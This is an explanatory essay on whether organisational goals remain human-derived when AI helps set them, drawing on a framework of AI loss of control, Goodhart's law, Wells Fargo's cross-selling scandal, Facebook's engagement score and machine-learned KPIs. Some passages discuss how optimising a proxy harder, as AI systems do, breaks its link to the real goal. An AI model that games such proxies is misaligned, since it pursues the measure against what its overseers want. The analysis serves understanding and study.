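# Can an organisation's goals stay human-derived when AI systems help set them?

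## What it means for an organisation's goals to be human-derived

The goals of companies, public agencies, charities and universities can be broad, such as restoring patients to health, or narrow, such as answering most phone calls within a minute. People have traditionally set these goals. Founders write a mission, boards choose a direction, and managers turn it into targets and key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers an organisation uses to judge its progress. AI systems now take part in this work. Managers ask language models (AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in response to instructions) to draft strategies. Analysts use machine learning to pick performance measures. Some businesses hand parts of their operations to AI agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction.

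When AI systems help set an organisation's goals, those goals may drift toward whatever the systems can measure, optimise or readily suggest. One proposed safeguard is to require a trace for every goal, a record linking it to the higher goal, the reasons and the people it came from. Whether a trace can keep goals "human-derived" depends on what that phrase means, which in turn depends on what it means for an organisation to have a goal.

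### How an organisation can have goals

A company has no mind of its own, so saying that it wants something needs justification. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a functional one. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, does not count as controlling the sunrise. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The paper calls whatever sets goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. A company counts as an entity, whether or not it is conscious, because its members settle on some outcomes over others through negotiation, votes and chains of command, and then direct staff and money toward them.

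Chin and colleagues discuss an objection to this kind of steering from the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec recommend, observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is already close to control in the looser sense that they themselves use. For example, a delivery firm gets most of its parcels delivered by setting routes, rules and bonuses, without directing its drivers' every movement.

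Goals in this framework form a hierarchy, in which an entity adopts lower-level goals to serve higher-level ones. Ideals, at the top, are the organisation's mission, long-range vision and reasons for existing. Strategic goals are next, and are abstract, long-term and hard to prove mistaken when they are set. Tactical goals are more definite. Operational goals, at the bottom, are procedural, and a manager can usually check them during the work or soon after it. A goal's level depends on the viewpoint. Hiring one driver is an operational matter for the delivery firm, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver.

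Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if acting on one puts the other at risk. Alignment in this sense depends on the effects of acting on a goal, so a sales target can cite the company's mission and still damage it. Even a trace that faithfully records why someone expected the target to help cannot establish whether it does.

### Three senses of "human-derived"

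If one of these goals began as a suggestion from an AI system, whether it is still human-derived depends on which of three things the phrase means. Chin and colleagues do not separate these senses, and the division here is a working stipulation, not established usage. In the first sense, a person thought of the goal. In the second, the people with the authority to decide knowingly endorsed it, meaning that they understood what it would require and what it would crowd out, and accepted it for reasons they could give. In the third, people can still change the goal for their own reasons.

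An imaginary museum shows that proposing a goal, endorsing it and being able to change it are separate things. The museum's board asks a language model for ideas, and the model suggests doubling visits by school classes. The trustees spend an evening on the idea, work out what the research department would lose, and adopt it. They have endorsed a goal that none of them proposed. A year later the museum signs a ten-year grant that pays per pupil, and the trustees can no longer afford to drop the target. They genuinely endorsed it, but they have lost the power to change it. The museum also still buys every Roman coin found in the county, as its founder proposed in 1921. The board could end this policy at its next meeting, but no living trustee has ever considered the reason for it.

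The three senses also have different weaknesses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, can weaken endorsement. A board can vote on a plan that nobody present has examined, and Chin and colleagues think this danger is greatest for strategic goals, because it takes so long to find out that they are wrong. An organisation can lose changeability without any lapse of judgement. Chin and colleagues describe one that buys an AI system at great expense to pursue certain goals, later wants different ones, and finds the system too expensive to replace.

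Origin is probably the weakest guarantee of the three. People propose plenty of bad goals, and a sound idea is no worse for having come from software. Origin does matter for the range of options. If every candidate goal came from one tool, the trustees can knowingly endorse their choice and still have chosen from a list that no person drew up.

### Revising a goal and drifting from it

Changing a goal is not in itself a failure. Chin and colleagues consider an entity to have lost some control if it cannot set or re-set its goals. Their example is a tourist who meets a blocked road on the way to the airport, refuses to leave the planned route, and so misses the flight and loses the holiday. A retailer that closes all its shops to sell online has changed a very high-level goal, perhaps wisely.

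Goal drift, by contrast, occurs when the goals an organisation actually pursues move away from its original higher-level goals without anyone deliberately deciding to change them. Chin and colleagues, who also call this "goal shift", give the example of a research community that moves from publishing good research to maximising the number of publications. They cite a report that this happened in psychology and set off its reproducibility crisis, the discovery that many published results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Psychologists did not collectively decide to make this change. Individual researchers deliberately chose which paper to write next and where to send it, but those were decisions about lower-level goals.

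Their own test counts a shift as bad if the new goal is unattainable or threatens a higher-level goal. The definition of drift above depends on how the change came about, not on its result. The two usually agree, but a board that knowingly replaces a sound strategy with a foolish one has made a mistake without drifting. The first test doesn't work at the top of the hierarchy, where there is no higher goal to threaten, so only the way the goal changed can distinguish revision from drift.

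Either test needs a baseline, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Chin and colleagues allow that an entity may never state its goals and that observers may infer them from conduct. Their example is the field of mathematics, which never formally adopted the aim of discovering mathematical truths. But if conduct is the only evidence of a goal, observers cannot distinguish a change in conduct from a change of goal, so they cannot detect drift. An organisation that wants to notice drift needs a statement of its purposes that does not simply follow its behaviour.

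### The argument that AI planning tools cause drift

In a short passage on goal-setting, Chin and colleagues apply the framework to firms, governments and other coordinated groups. Their argument has roughly five steps.

1. Organisations increasingly adopt AI-generated plans as the immediate source of their stated objectives, where they might have treated them as one input among several.

2. AI systems for management consulting typically optimise for short-horizon proxies such as revenue growth, cost reduction and market share. (A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what is wanted.) These are easy to quantify precisely because they leave out values that are harder to specify.

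3. When nobody can fully explain the reasoning behind a recommendation, the organisation risks adopting it without enough critical evaluation.

4. The organisation also skips re-anchoring, the step of checking a proposed goal against its higher-level goals before adopting it.

5. Its formal objectives may then move further and further from its actual values "without any single decision being clearly wrong".

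This is a proposed mechanism, and the passage reports no organisation in which anyone measured the divergence. Chin and colleagues illustrate the trend in the first step with PromptQL, a project whose engineers help client firms build and run AI analysts for $900 an hour. This example shows that such services are on sale, but little about what clients do with the advice. For the second step, they cite a blog post that Adam Asch wrote in February 2025 for the Balanced Scorecard Institute, a firm that trains managers in strategy. Asch sensibly recommends that AI remain an advisory tool and that people stay accountable for strategic decisions, but a practitioner's blog post is weak evidence for a claim about what a whole class of software optimises. The claim is also less obvious for a general-purpose language model, which nobody trained to raise a client's market share, than for a tool built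 around financial targets.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the errors accumulate. If planners started afresh from the mission every year, the bias toward what is measurable would recur without growing. It grows when they take last year's objectives as given and build on them. The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step. Chin and colleagues prefer to give AI an advisory role in setting strategic goals. This remedy mainly addresses the first step, but failing to return to the mission would do harm even if every adviser were human.

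### Older accounts: goal displacement and Goodhart's law

Sociologists described such harm long before anyone planned with computers. They call it goal displacement, in which a means replaces the end it was supposed to serve. Robert Michels, in *Political Parties* (1911), found it in the European socialist parties, above all the German one. Members had built a large organisation to transform society, but its leaders came to treat preserving the organisation as the aim, which made them wary of anything that might endanger it. Robert K. Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" describes goal displacement in bureaucracies. Officials follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, but in time following them becomes the purpose, even when this prevents the office from providing the service it exists to provide.

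People proposed every goal in both accounts, so human authorship does not prevent drift. The case against AI planning tools therefore has to be that they make this old process faster, stronger or harder to notice.

When the means is a number, Goodhart's law is relevant: a measure tends to lose its link to what it measures once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Keith Hoskin extended this to measures and targets in general in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law differs from surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Goodhart's law can affect even a manager who knows that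 a KPI is only a proxy.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal form, heavy selection leads to conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when wind is too strong for the gauge measuring it. In the causal form, the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything. In the adversarial form, people with different goals exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true,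 the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form as the simplest and the only unavoidable one. They model it as M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure. A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but noise probably also raised M, so G will on average be lower than M. They consider AI a special concern because all these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the measure.

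### A chain of good proxies

Organisations seldom stop at one proxy. Consider a customer-support department whose goal is that customers' problems get solved. Nobody can observe that directly for every customer, so the managers rely on follow-up interviews. Interviews are expensive, so they move to a survey score, then to the share of cases that customers do not reopen, then to the speed with which staff resolve a case, and finally to the number of cases closed per hour. Suppose that each of these five proxies has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal. (The numbers are invented; 0.9 is generous for measures of this kind.)

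If the relationships are linear and each new proxy adds an error independent of everything earlier in the chain, the correlations multiply. The correlation with the original goal then falls from 0.90 at the first proxy, the interviews, to about 0.59 (0.9⁵) at the fifth, cases closed per hour. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the goal that a proxy accounts for, which is 81 per cent for the interviews and 35 per cent for cases closed per hour. A team that scores two standard deviations above average in the interviews is, on average, 1.8 above in problems actually solved, compared with about 1.2 for a team with the same lead in cases closed per hour.

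A manager who compares the fifth proxy with the fourth finds a correlation of 0.9 and has no reason to object, and the same was true at every earlier step. Goals can drift in this way without anyone making a clearly wrong decision. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the basic error as an ignored intermediary, where someone assumes that a metric tracks the goal directly when something in between adds its own noise. Re-anchoring would mean comparing cases closed per hour with solved problems. But the department adopted proxies because it could not readily measure solved problems, so the check has to rest on judgement or on an occasional costly study of a sample of customers.

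The figure of 0.59 depends on the errors being independent. Without that assumption, the same five correlations of 0.9 are compatible with any final value from 1 down to about −0.63. The final value can reach 1 only if later errors cancel earlier ones. It falls to about −0.63 if each step shifts weight away from the goal and toward the same irrelevant factor, such as how easy the cases were to begin with. Chin and colleagues fear something like this second pattern, because in their account the planning tools all neglect the same hard-to-quantify values, so 0.59 could be too high for the case they have in mind.

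Even with independent errors, an overall correlation can mislead about the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same basic model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The correlation with the goal then turns negative among the top values of the measure, which are the options a planner picks. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work with a formal account that does not assume independence. A measure can also mislead when its relationship to the goal changes at high values. For example, closing cases faster may go along with solving problems up to some speed, beyond which staff are closing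 cases they have not solved.

The calculation also assumes that people only observe the proxies. Once bonuses depend on cases closed per hour, staff have a reason to split one complaint into three cases or close difficult ones early, and the correlation of 0.9 an analyst found beforehand may no longer hold after the first pay round.

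## Measures that displaced their purpose at Wells Fargo and Facebook

Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, largely because managers judged them by the number of products they sold. They did this without machine learning. In 2018 Facebook changed the score that its machine-learning models maximised when selecting which posts people see, and its own researchers later warned that the new score favoured angry and divisive posts. People proposed the goal and picked the measure at both companies, so comparing them gives some idea of what machine learning adds to an old problem. The comparison is rough because a bank and a social network differ in many other ways.

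### What cross-selling was for

From 1998, Wells Fargo built its retail business around cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card to someone who already has a current account. Much of what is known about the consequences comes from the Department of Justice's 2020 *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true.

Wells Fargo told investors that cross-selling was its "primary strategy". Beyond raising revenue, the strategy was meant to offer customers products that they wanted, needed and would use. "We start with what the customer needs," the bank wrote in its 2012 statement of vision and values. It measured success by the number of accounts and products per household, which it published from at least 2000 until the third quarter of 2016.

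On paper, the bank's goals formed a clear hierarchy: a branch's daily sales target served the ratio, the ratio served the cross-selling strategy, and the strategy served customers' needs. Anyone could have traced these links in the bank's own publications. The ratio was probably a reasonable proxy at first, because people who trust their bank tend to buy more from it. But it also counted accounts that customers didn't use or even know about.

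### How the pressure reached the branches

Some executives' pay depended partly on growth in cross-selling. One was Carrie Tolstedt, who from 2007 headed the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Her division raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people in the division thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted.

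Wells Fargo's independent directors produced the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) with an outside law firm after 100 interviews. It describes how an annual plan turned into daily pressure. Scorecards, updated daily, compared each employee with the plan. Regional managers ranked their branches, and some telephoned subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Each year a campaign called Jump into January raised the daily targets for a month. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed a line, and the managers under them had to run past it to a whiteboard and report their sales.

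Wells Fargo's bonuses were modest: in early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who cheated mostly blamed the pressure, not the bonuses, and many believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later brought charges against five former executives. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* alleges that managers monitored staff daily or even hourly, and quotes an employee who complained in 2012 that the goals had reached the "must cheat to achieve" level.

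Staff called the cheating "gaming". They forged signatures, made up PINs to activate debit cards nobody had ordered, and persuaded relatives to open accounts they didn't want. Some changed customers' phone numbers and email addresses, sometimes to keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching those customers. This damaged one of the few measures that might have shown that the sales count no longer reflected customers' needs. The directors found that the chief executive, John Stumpf, had taken comfort from good survey results, although it is unclear how much the false contact details had improved them.

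The errors also accumulated. When the division's leaders set a new year's targets, they rarely allowed for the false and unwanted accounts in the previous year's total, so successful cheating raised the baseline for the next year's growth. Chin and colleagues' argument about AI planning tools depends on this kind of accumulation, which happened at Wells Fargo without AI.

### A second measure, and what happened to it

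The bank did have a check on quality called the funding rate, which was the share of new checking and savings accounts that had received more than a trivial deposit. Wells Fargo's directors reported that this rate fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, as the sales targets became harder to meet. It recovered to more than 95 per cent by 2016, after the bank had begun to ease the targets and police the cheating.

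The second measure, the share of new accounts with money in them, was a fair warning sign, but it also became a target. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if that share fell below 85 per cent. Arizona's regional head told a subordinate to stay above 87.5 per cent and reminded them of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Other employees moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts so that the accounts would count as funded, a practice known as simulated funding.

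Tolstedt warned Stumpf in a 2004 email that a bank which looked at "one metric alone" was asking for low-value, unfunded accounts. Her division nevertheless continued to publish the ratio as proof of success. It reported a record for 2013, when the ratio rose by 0.11. The Department of Justice attributes 0.04 of that rise to active global remittance accounts, which the bank had newly added to the calculation without telling investors, and the rest to accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

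In 2015 the division's leaders began developing a better measure, "active cross-sell", which left out unused products. They recognised that as many as a tenth of the accounts in the published ratio had been idle for 12 months. They considered releasing the new figure but never did, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

### Accounts and penalties

The best-known count comes from Wells Fargo's own analysis of accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015, reported in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016). Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that "may not have been authorized". The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. In 2017 a review that covered more years raised the total to about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts, and many later writers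 dropped the word "potentially". In 2020 the bank admitted to millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products from 2002 to 2016.

Only about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred fees, which totalled about $2 million, or roughly $1.30 per suspect account. The accounts were nearly worthless to the bank except for adding to the count. The OCC alleges that they inflated the cross-selling ratio and therefore the share price, and that the same pressure also produced more legitimate sales than the bank could otherwise have made.

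In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to Los Angeles (CFPB, 2016). The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes the three parts of the 2020 settlement: a civil settlement over false bank records, an agreement to defer criminal prosecution for three years, and a case about misleading investors, for which the SEC (2020), the American securities regulator, received $500 million to return to them. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people, almost all of them branch employees, and abolished product sales goals in its branches in 2016. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets from 2018 until June 2025.

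Whether this was goal drift depends on whose decisions one considers. The Community Bank's leaders knew about the bad accounts and accepted them as a normal part of doing business, which is close to a deliberate choice. But the board had endorsed selling according to customers' needs. It was told that a few dishonest employees were to blame, and it learned only from the 2016 settlements how many people the bank had dismissed. The bank as a whole moved away from its stated goal without a decision by the people entitled to change that goal.

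### Experiments on surrogation

Managers who believe that a number is the strategy will chase it without being pressured. This belief is called surrogation. In *Lost in Translation*, the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested what strengthens it. They started from the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager trying to judge whether customers are loyal, for example, might look up the survey score and take that as the answer.

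Two experiments compared paying managers on a single measure of a strategic aim with paying them on several. Surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the aim itself, was stronger with the single measure. Having several seems to help people remember that none of them is the strategy. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the effect can occur even when pay doesn't depend on the measure, because keeping the measure and the aim separate takes mental effort.

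The trio's follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), tested whether taking part in setting the strategy reduces surrogation. It did, but only when managers actually chose the strategy. The researchers had also expected deliberation about the strategy to help, but it made no detectable difference. This bears directly on knowing endorsement. If the finding generalises, managers who discuss a strategy selected by somebody else get little protection. The same might hold for a strategy selected by a language model, although these experiments did not involve one. The experiments also tested individual judgement, so they don't show how whole companies behave.

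Bill Tayler and Michael Harris later applied the idea to Wells Fargo in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article. They argue that the bank's strategy was to build long relationships with customers and that cross-selling was only a metric. Their evidence is a phrase from the bank's earnings report for the third quarter of 2016, when the scandal was already public. For years before that, the bank had told investors that cross-selling was its strategy.

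Surrogation also explains some people's behaviour better than others'. An employee who forges a signature hasn't confused the forged account with a customer's need. Regional managers, who repeatedly objected that the targets produced worthless accounts, could tell the measure from its purpose too. Goodhart's law, backed by the threat of dismissal, is the simpler explanation for what happened in the branches. Surrogation may better explain the behaviour of executives such as Stumpf, who mostly saw the totals. Harris and Tayler recommend using several measures, which should reduce confusion, but simulated funding suggests that this does much less to stop people who cheat knowingly.

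### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He reasoned that talking with friends and family tends to be good for well-being, while passively watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

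Facebook also had a commercial motive. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) drew on internal documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen. These showed that users had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and that staff worried users might eventually leave.

A ranking model cannot act on the word "meaningful", so Facebook's staff gave points to actions. A like earned one point. A reaction such as love or anger earned five, and so did resharing a post without adding text. A significant comment, or a reshare with text, earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. In simplified form, the models estimated the probability pᵢ that a given user would respond to a post in each of these ways, multiplied it by the weight wᵢ, and added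 up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The following example uses the reported weights and leaves out the multipliers and the many other signals in the real system. The predicted responses are invented.

| Predicted responses per 1,000 viewers | Points each | Friend's baby photo | Post calling a politician a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 20 |
| Reactions (love for the photo, anger for the accusation) | 5 | 10 | 40 |
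| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 6 | 25 |
| Total responses | | 136 | 105 |
| Total points | | 350 | 1,070 |

More people respond to the baby photo, but the accusation scores three times as many points and appears first. Comments account for 750 of the accusation's 1,070 points, and these weights give a quarrel in the comments as many points as a conversation between friends.

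### How others adapted, and what Facebook corrected

Publishers and political parties could tell what the ranking favoured from which of their posts did well, even without seeing the weights. Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 about a divisive post on things white people say, which had done far better than material his staff considered more worthwhile. He said they felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. This is the team's estimate of its own posts, so it is only suggestive evidence about Polish politics as a whole.

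Facebook's data scientists concluded that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing the extra weight the system gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for civic and health topics. In April 2020 a manager reported after a meeting with Zuckerberg that he did not want to extend the change widely if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, by which she meant the score. Facebook had introduced the score to represent a purpose, and was now using it to judge any correction meant to serve that purpose. Lars Backstrom, then a senior engineering executive, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a separate team to deal with this.

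Facebook took more than three years to stop giving weight to the anger reaction. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) traced the changes through the same leaked documents in the *Washington Post* article *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"*. Facebook had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017. It lowered anger to four in 2018, cut all reactions to one and a half in April 2020, and set anger to zero and love to two that September. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and their activity did not fall, so the feared trade-off did not exist in this case.

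With the September weights and the others unchanged, the photo in the example scores 320 points and the accusation 870, so the accusation still ranks higher. The two would tie only if a significant comment were worth about as much as a like. Facebook went further for political posts in August 2021, when it announced that it would put less emphasis on how likely users were to comment on or share them.

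### What the feed experiments found

The largest experiments give little support to the conclusion that the ranking made people more polarised, although the leaked documents suggest it. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election. For three months they replaced the ranked feed of randomly chosen, consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil language, but they saw more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts also left polarisation unchanged, and its participants knew less about the news.

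These results are strong evidence about three months of use by adults who had been on Facebook for years, but weaker evidence about the 2018 score. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, so the comparison group was using an unusually cautious version of the ranking. The experiments also could not show what happens when publishers and parties everywhere adapt to a score, because only some users' feeds changed and publishers had no reason to behave differently.

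Turning off a ranking algorithm may also fail to undo its effects. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted toward more conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable shift. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch.

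Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In early 2023 they collected posts from Twitter users' ranked and chronological timelines and asked the users about each post. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the ranking picked expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological timelines. Users said that the political posts the ranking picked made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these posts to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the ranked selection for posts in general, so engagement was a poor proxy for their preferences mainly when the posts were political.

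The researchers then re-ordered the same posts by users' stated preferences. Angry and hostile posts became less common, although the new order may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Software can sort posts by either measure, so much of the fault lies in the choice of measure rather than in automated ranking.

### Facebook since 2025

The 2018 score and the Facebook feed it was designed for are now history. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the American government's claim that Meta holds an illegal monopoly in personal social networking. According to his opinion, Americans spend only about 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts. They spend most of the rest on videos and other material from accounts they have no personal tie to, which is roughly what Zuckerberg said in 2018 he wanted less of. This is not clearly drift, since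 Meta's leaders openly decided to compete with the video service TikTok. In March 2025 the company also added a separate tab that shows only friends' posts.

Meta also reversed its treatment of political content. In January 2025 it announced that it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like any other content, using signals such as likes and views to predict what is "meaningful" to them. It had used the same word in 2018, but with different measurements.

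Evidence on well-being, the original purpose, has grown too. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid Facebook users to stay off the site for six weeks before the 2020 election and found that their reported mood improved slightly, by about 0.06 standard deviations. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe an internal Meta study from 2020, Project Mercury, in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta suppressed the result, while Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Both studies tested staying off Facebook entirely, so neither shows how much of the effect came from the ranking.

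### What machine learning changed

A sales target at Wells Fargo had to pass through several layers of managers, and every false account required an employee to do something they could have refused to do. Many did refuse, or complained to the ethics line, executives or newspapers. At Facebook, once engineers had installed the weights, the models applied them to the feeds of more than a billion people a day without such cooperation from employees, and nobody in the company had to deceive anyone. Most of the people who adapted to the measure were outside the company and acting legally, and Facebook could not discipline them as a bank disciplines its tellers.

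The same system made mistakes easier to correct. Facebook could try a new weight on a small share of its users, compare them with everyone else, and measure the effect within weeks. Wells Fargo had no similar way to test its sales plan. Yet the bank's leaders had known about gaming since 2002 and kept product sales goals until 2016, and Facebook kept rewarding anger from 2017 to 2020. Correction was slow at both companies because senior people took years to accept a lower figure on the measure they were using.

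The deepest difference is that Facebook's models needed a goal they could compute. A banker told to start with what the customer needs can ask the customer. A ranking model needs a value for every post and every user before it shows anything, and it learns best from the most plentiful data, which on a social network is clicks, comments and shares. People's considered opinions of what they saw are much scarcer.

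Language models have loosened this constraint. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one to identify hostile posts on X and move them up or down during the 2024 election campaign. Ten days of this shifted participants' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a hundred-point scale. A platform could therefore rank by a post's content as well as the reactions it attracts, but somebody would still have to decide what the model should look for and how much it should count. Wells Fargo could abolish its product sales goals and go on opening accounts, but if Facebook dropped one score, it would need another to rank posts unless it went back to showing the newest first.

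## Performance measures chosen by machine learning

Facebook's staff decided for themselves that a significant comment was worth 30 likes. A company can instead have software search its records for the best predictors of an outcome managers care about, such as revenue, and turn them into KPIs. People still choose the higher-level goal, while software picks the numbers employees work toward each day. Whether this limits goal drift or speeds it up depends on how good the predictions are and on what happens to purposes the records don't cover.

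### How software proposes a KPI

*The Future of Strategic Measurement* (Schrage, Kiron and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describes the practice. Analysts start with a strategic outcome, such as revenue. They gather data on things the company can influence, such as prices, and on outside conditions, such as freight costs or regulation. They then use machine learning to look for links between these factors and the outcome, and use the results to revise an old key performance indicator (KPI) or create a new one.

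Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace, wanted more transactions. It combined data on its merchants, such as how reliably they filled orders, where they were located and how much demand there was for their products, into a single score for merchant quality. The company used this score to direct customers to dependable sellers and to help weaker ones improve.

A marketing team at Google couldn't explain why its advertising was failing on one important channel. The team used a classification tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions about them. One of the best predictors of success was the share of showings in which a person both saw and heard the whole advertisement. Avinash Kaushik, then a senior director there, recalls a 30-point improvement within six months, but doesn't say what scale the points are on.

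Nobody on Kaushik's team had proposed that measure, but they could examine it, adopt it and later drop it. It was therefore human-derived in that people endorsed it and could change it, though it did not originate with them. Some companies may also give up human endorsement, the ability to change measures, or both. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Is Helping Companies Redefine, Not Just Improve, Performance*, organisations generate and refine KPIs "both with and without human intervention".

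### Wayfair's measure of lost sales

The online furniture retailer Wayfair used to count lost sales item by item. If it raised the price of a sofa and fewer people bought that sofa, it counted the difference as a loss. Fiona Tan, its chief technology officer, told Schrage and colleagues that the company then found in its data that 50 to 60 per cent of the customers it had counted as lost had bought something else in the same category. Wayfair now also calculates how many sales it keeps within the category after a price change.

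Suppose Wayfair raises the price of one sofa and loses 100 sales of it, but 55 of those customers buy a different sofa from Wayfair. The old measure shows 100 lost sales, but only 45 customers have left the category. A manager judged by the old measure might cut the price to win back all 100 customers, even though Wayfair still has 55 of them.

The new measure is closer to what the company wants, since the company presumably cares more about keeping the customer than about selling a particular sofa. Comparing a KPI with its purpose is a kind of re-anchoring. But the new measure is still a proxy, and a sale might count as kept even if the customer settles for a much cheaper sofa or later returns it. Tan herself warns about narrow KPIs, noting that pushing the profit on warranties, for example, could lead customers to buy fewer items.

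AI's contribution is unclear. Schrage and colleagues credit it with the discovery but name no method, and an ordinary database query could have found the same pattern. They conclude that the KPI "measurably improved outcomes for everybody" but publish no measurement. The case is decent evidence that data can expose a poor measure, but weak evidence that doing so requires machine learning.

### The survey behind the claims

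Schrage and colleagues surveyed managers in spring 2023 and analysed 3,043 responses from more than 25 industries and 100 countries. They also interviewed 17 executives who led AI projects. In the survey, 60 per cent said their organisations were trying to improve their KPIs, and 34 per cent said they used AI to create new ones. Nine in ten of those who used AI this way agreed that it had improved their KPIs, and this group also reported several benefits more often than other respondents.

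| Reported benefit | Organisations not creating KPIs with AI | Organisations creating KPIs with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives in line with objectives | 6% | 29% |
| More collaboration between employees | 11% | 44% |
| Better prediction of future performance | 13% | 45% |
| Greater financial benefit | 11% | 34% |
| Greater efficiency | 24% | 56% |

These figures can't establish the study's conclusion that "smarter KPIs lead to better outcomes." Companies with plenty of money and good data are probably more likely both to try AI and to do well even without it. The benefits are also self-reported, and managers who have backed an AI project have a reason to think it worked. BCG sponsored the study, employs three of its five authors, and sells AI projects to companies.

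The survey's 34 per cent figure is also a poor guide to practice in 2026, because the survey took place within months of ChatGPT's release, before language models had spread through most offices. The survey covers whole organisations but provides little evidence about goal drift. The closest item is whether incentives match objectives, and even among companies creating KPIs with AI, 71 per cent did not report that benefit.

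### Predicting a distant outcome

Many outcomes that organisations care about take years to appear. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways an organisation can lose sight of its situation, and so lose control. A surrogate index is meant to help by combining several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory.

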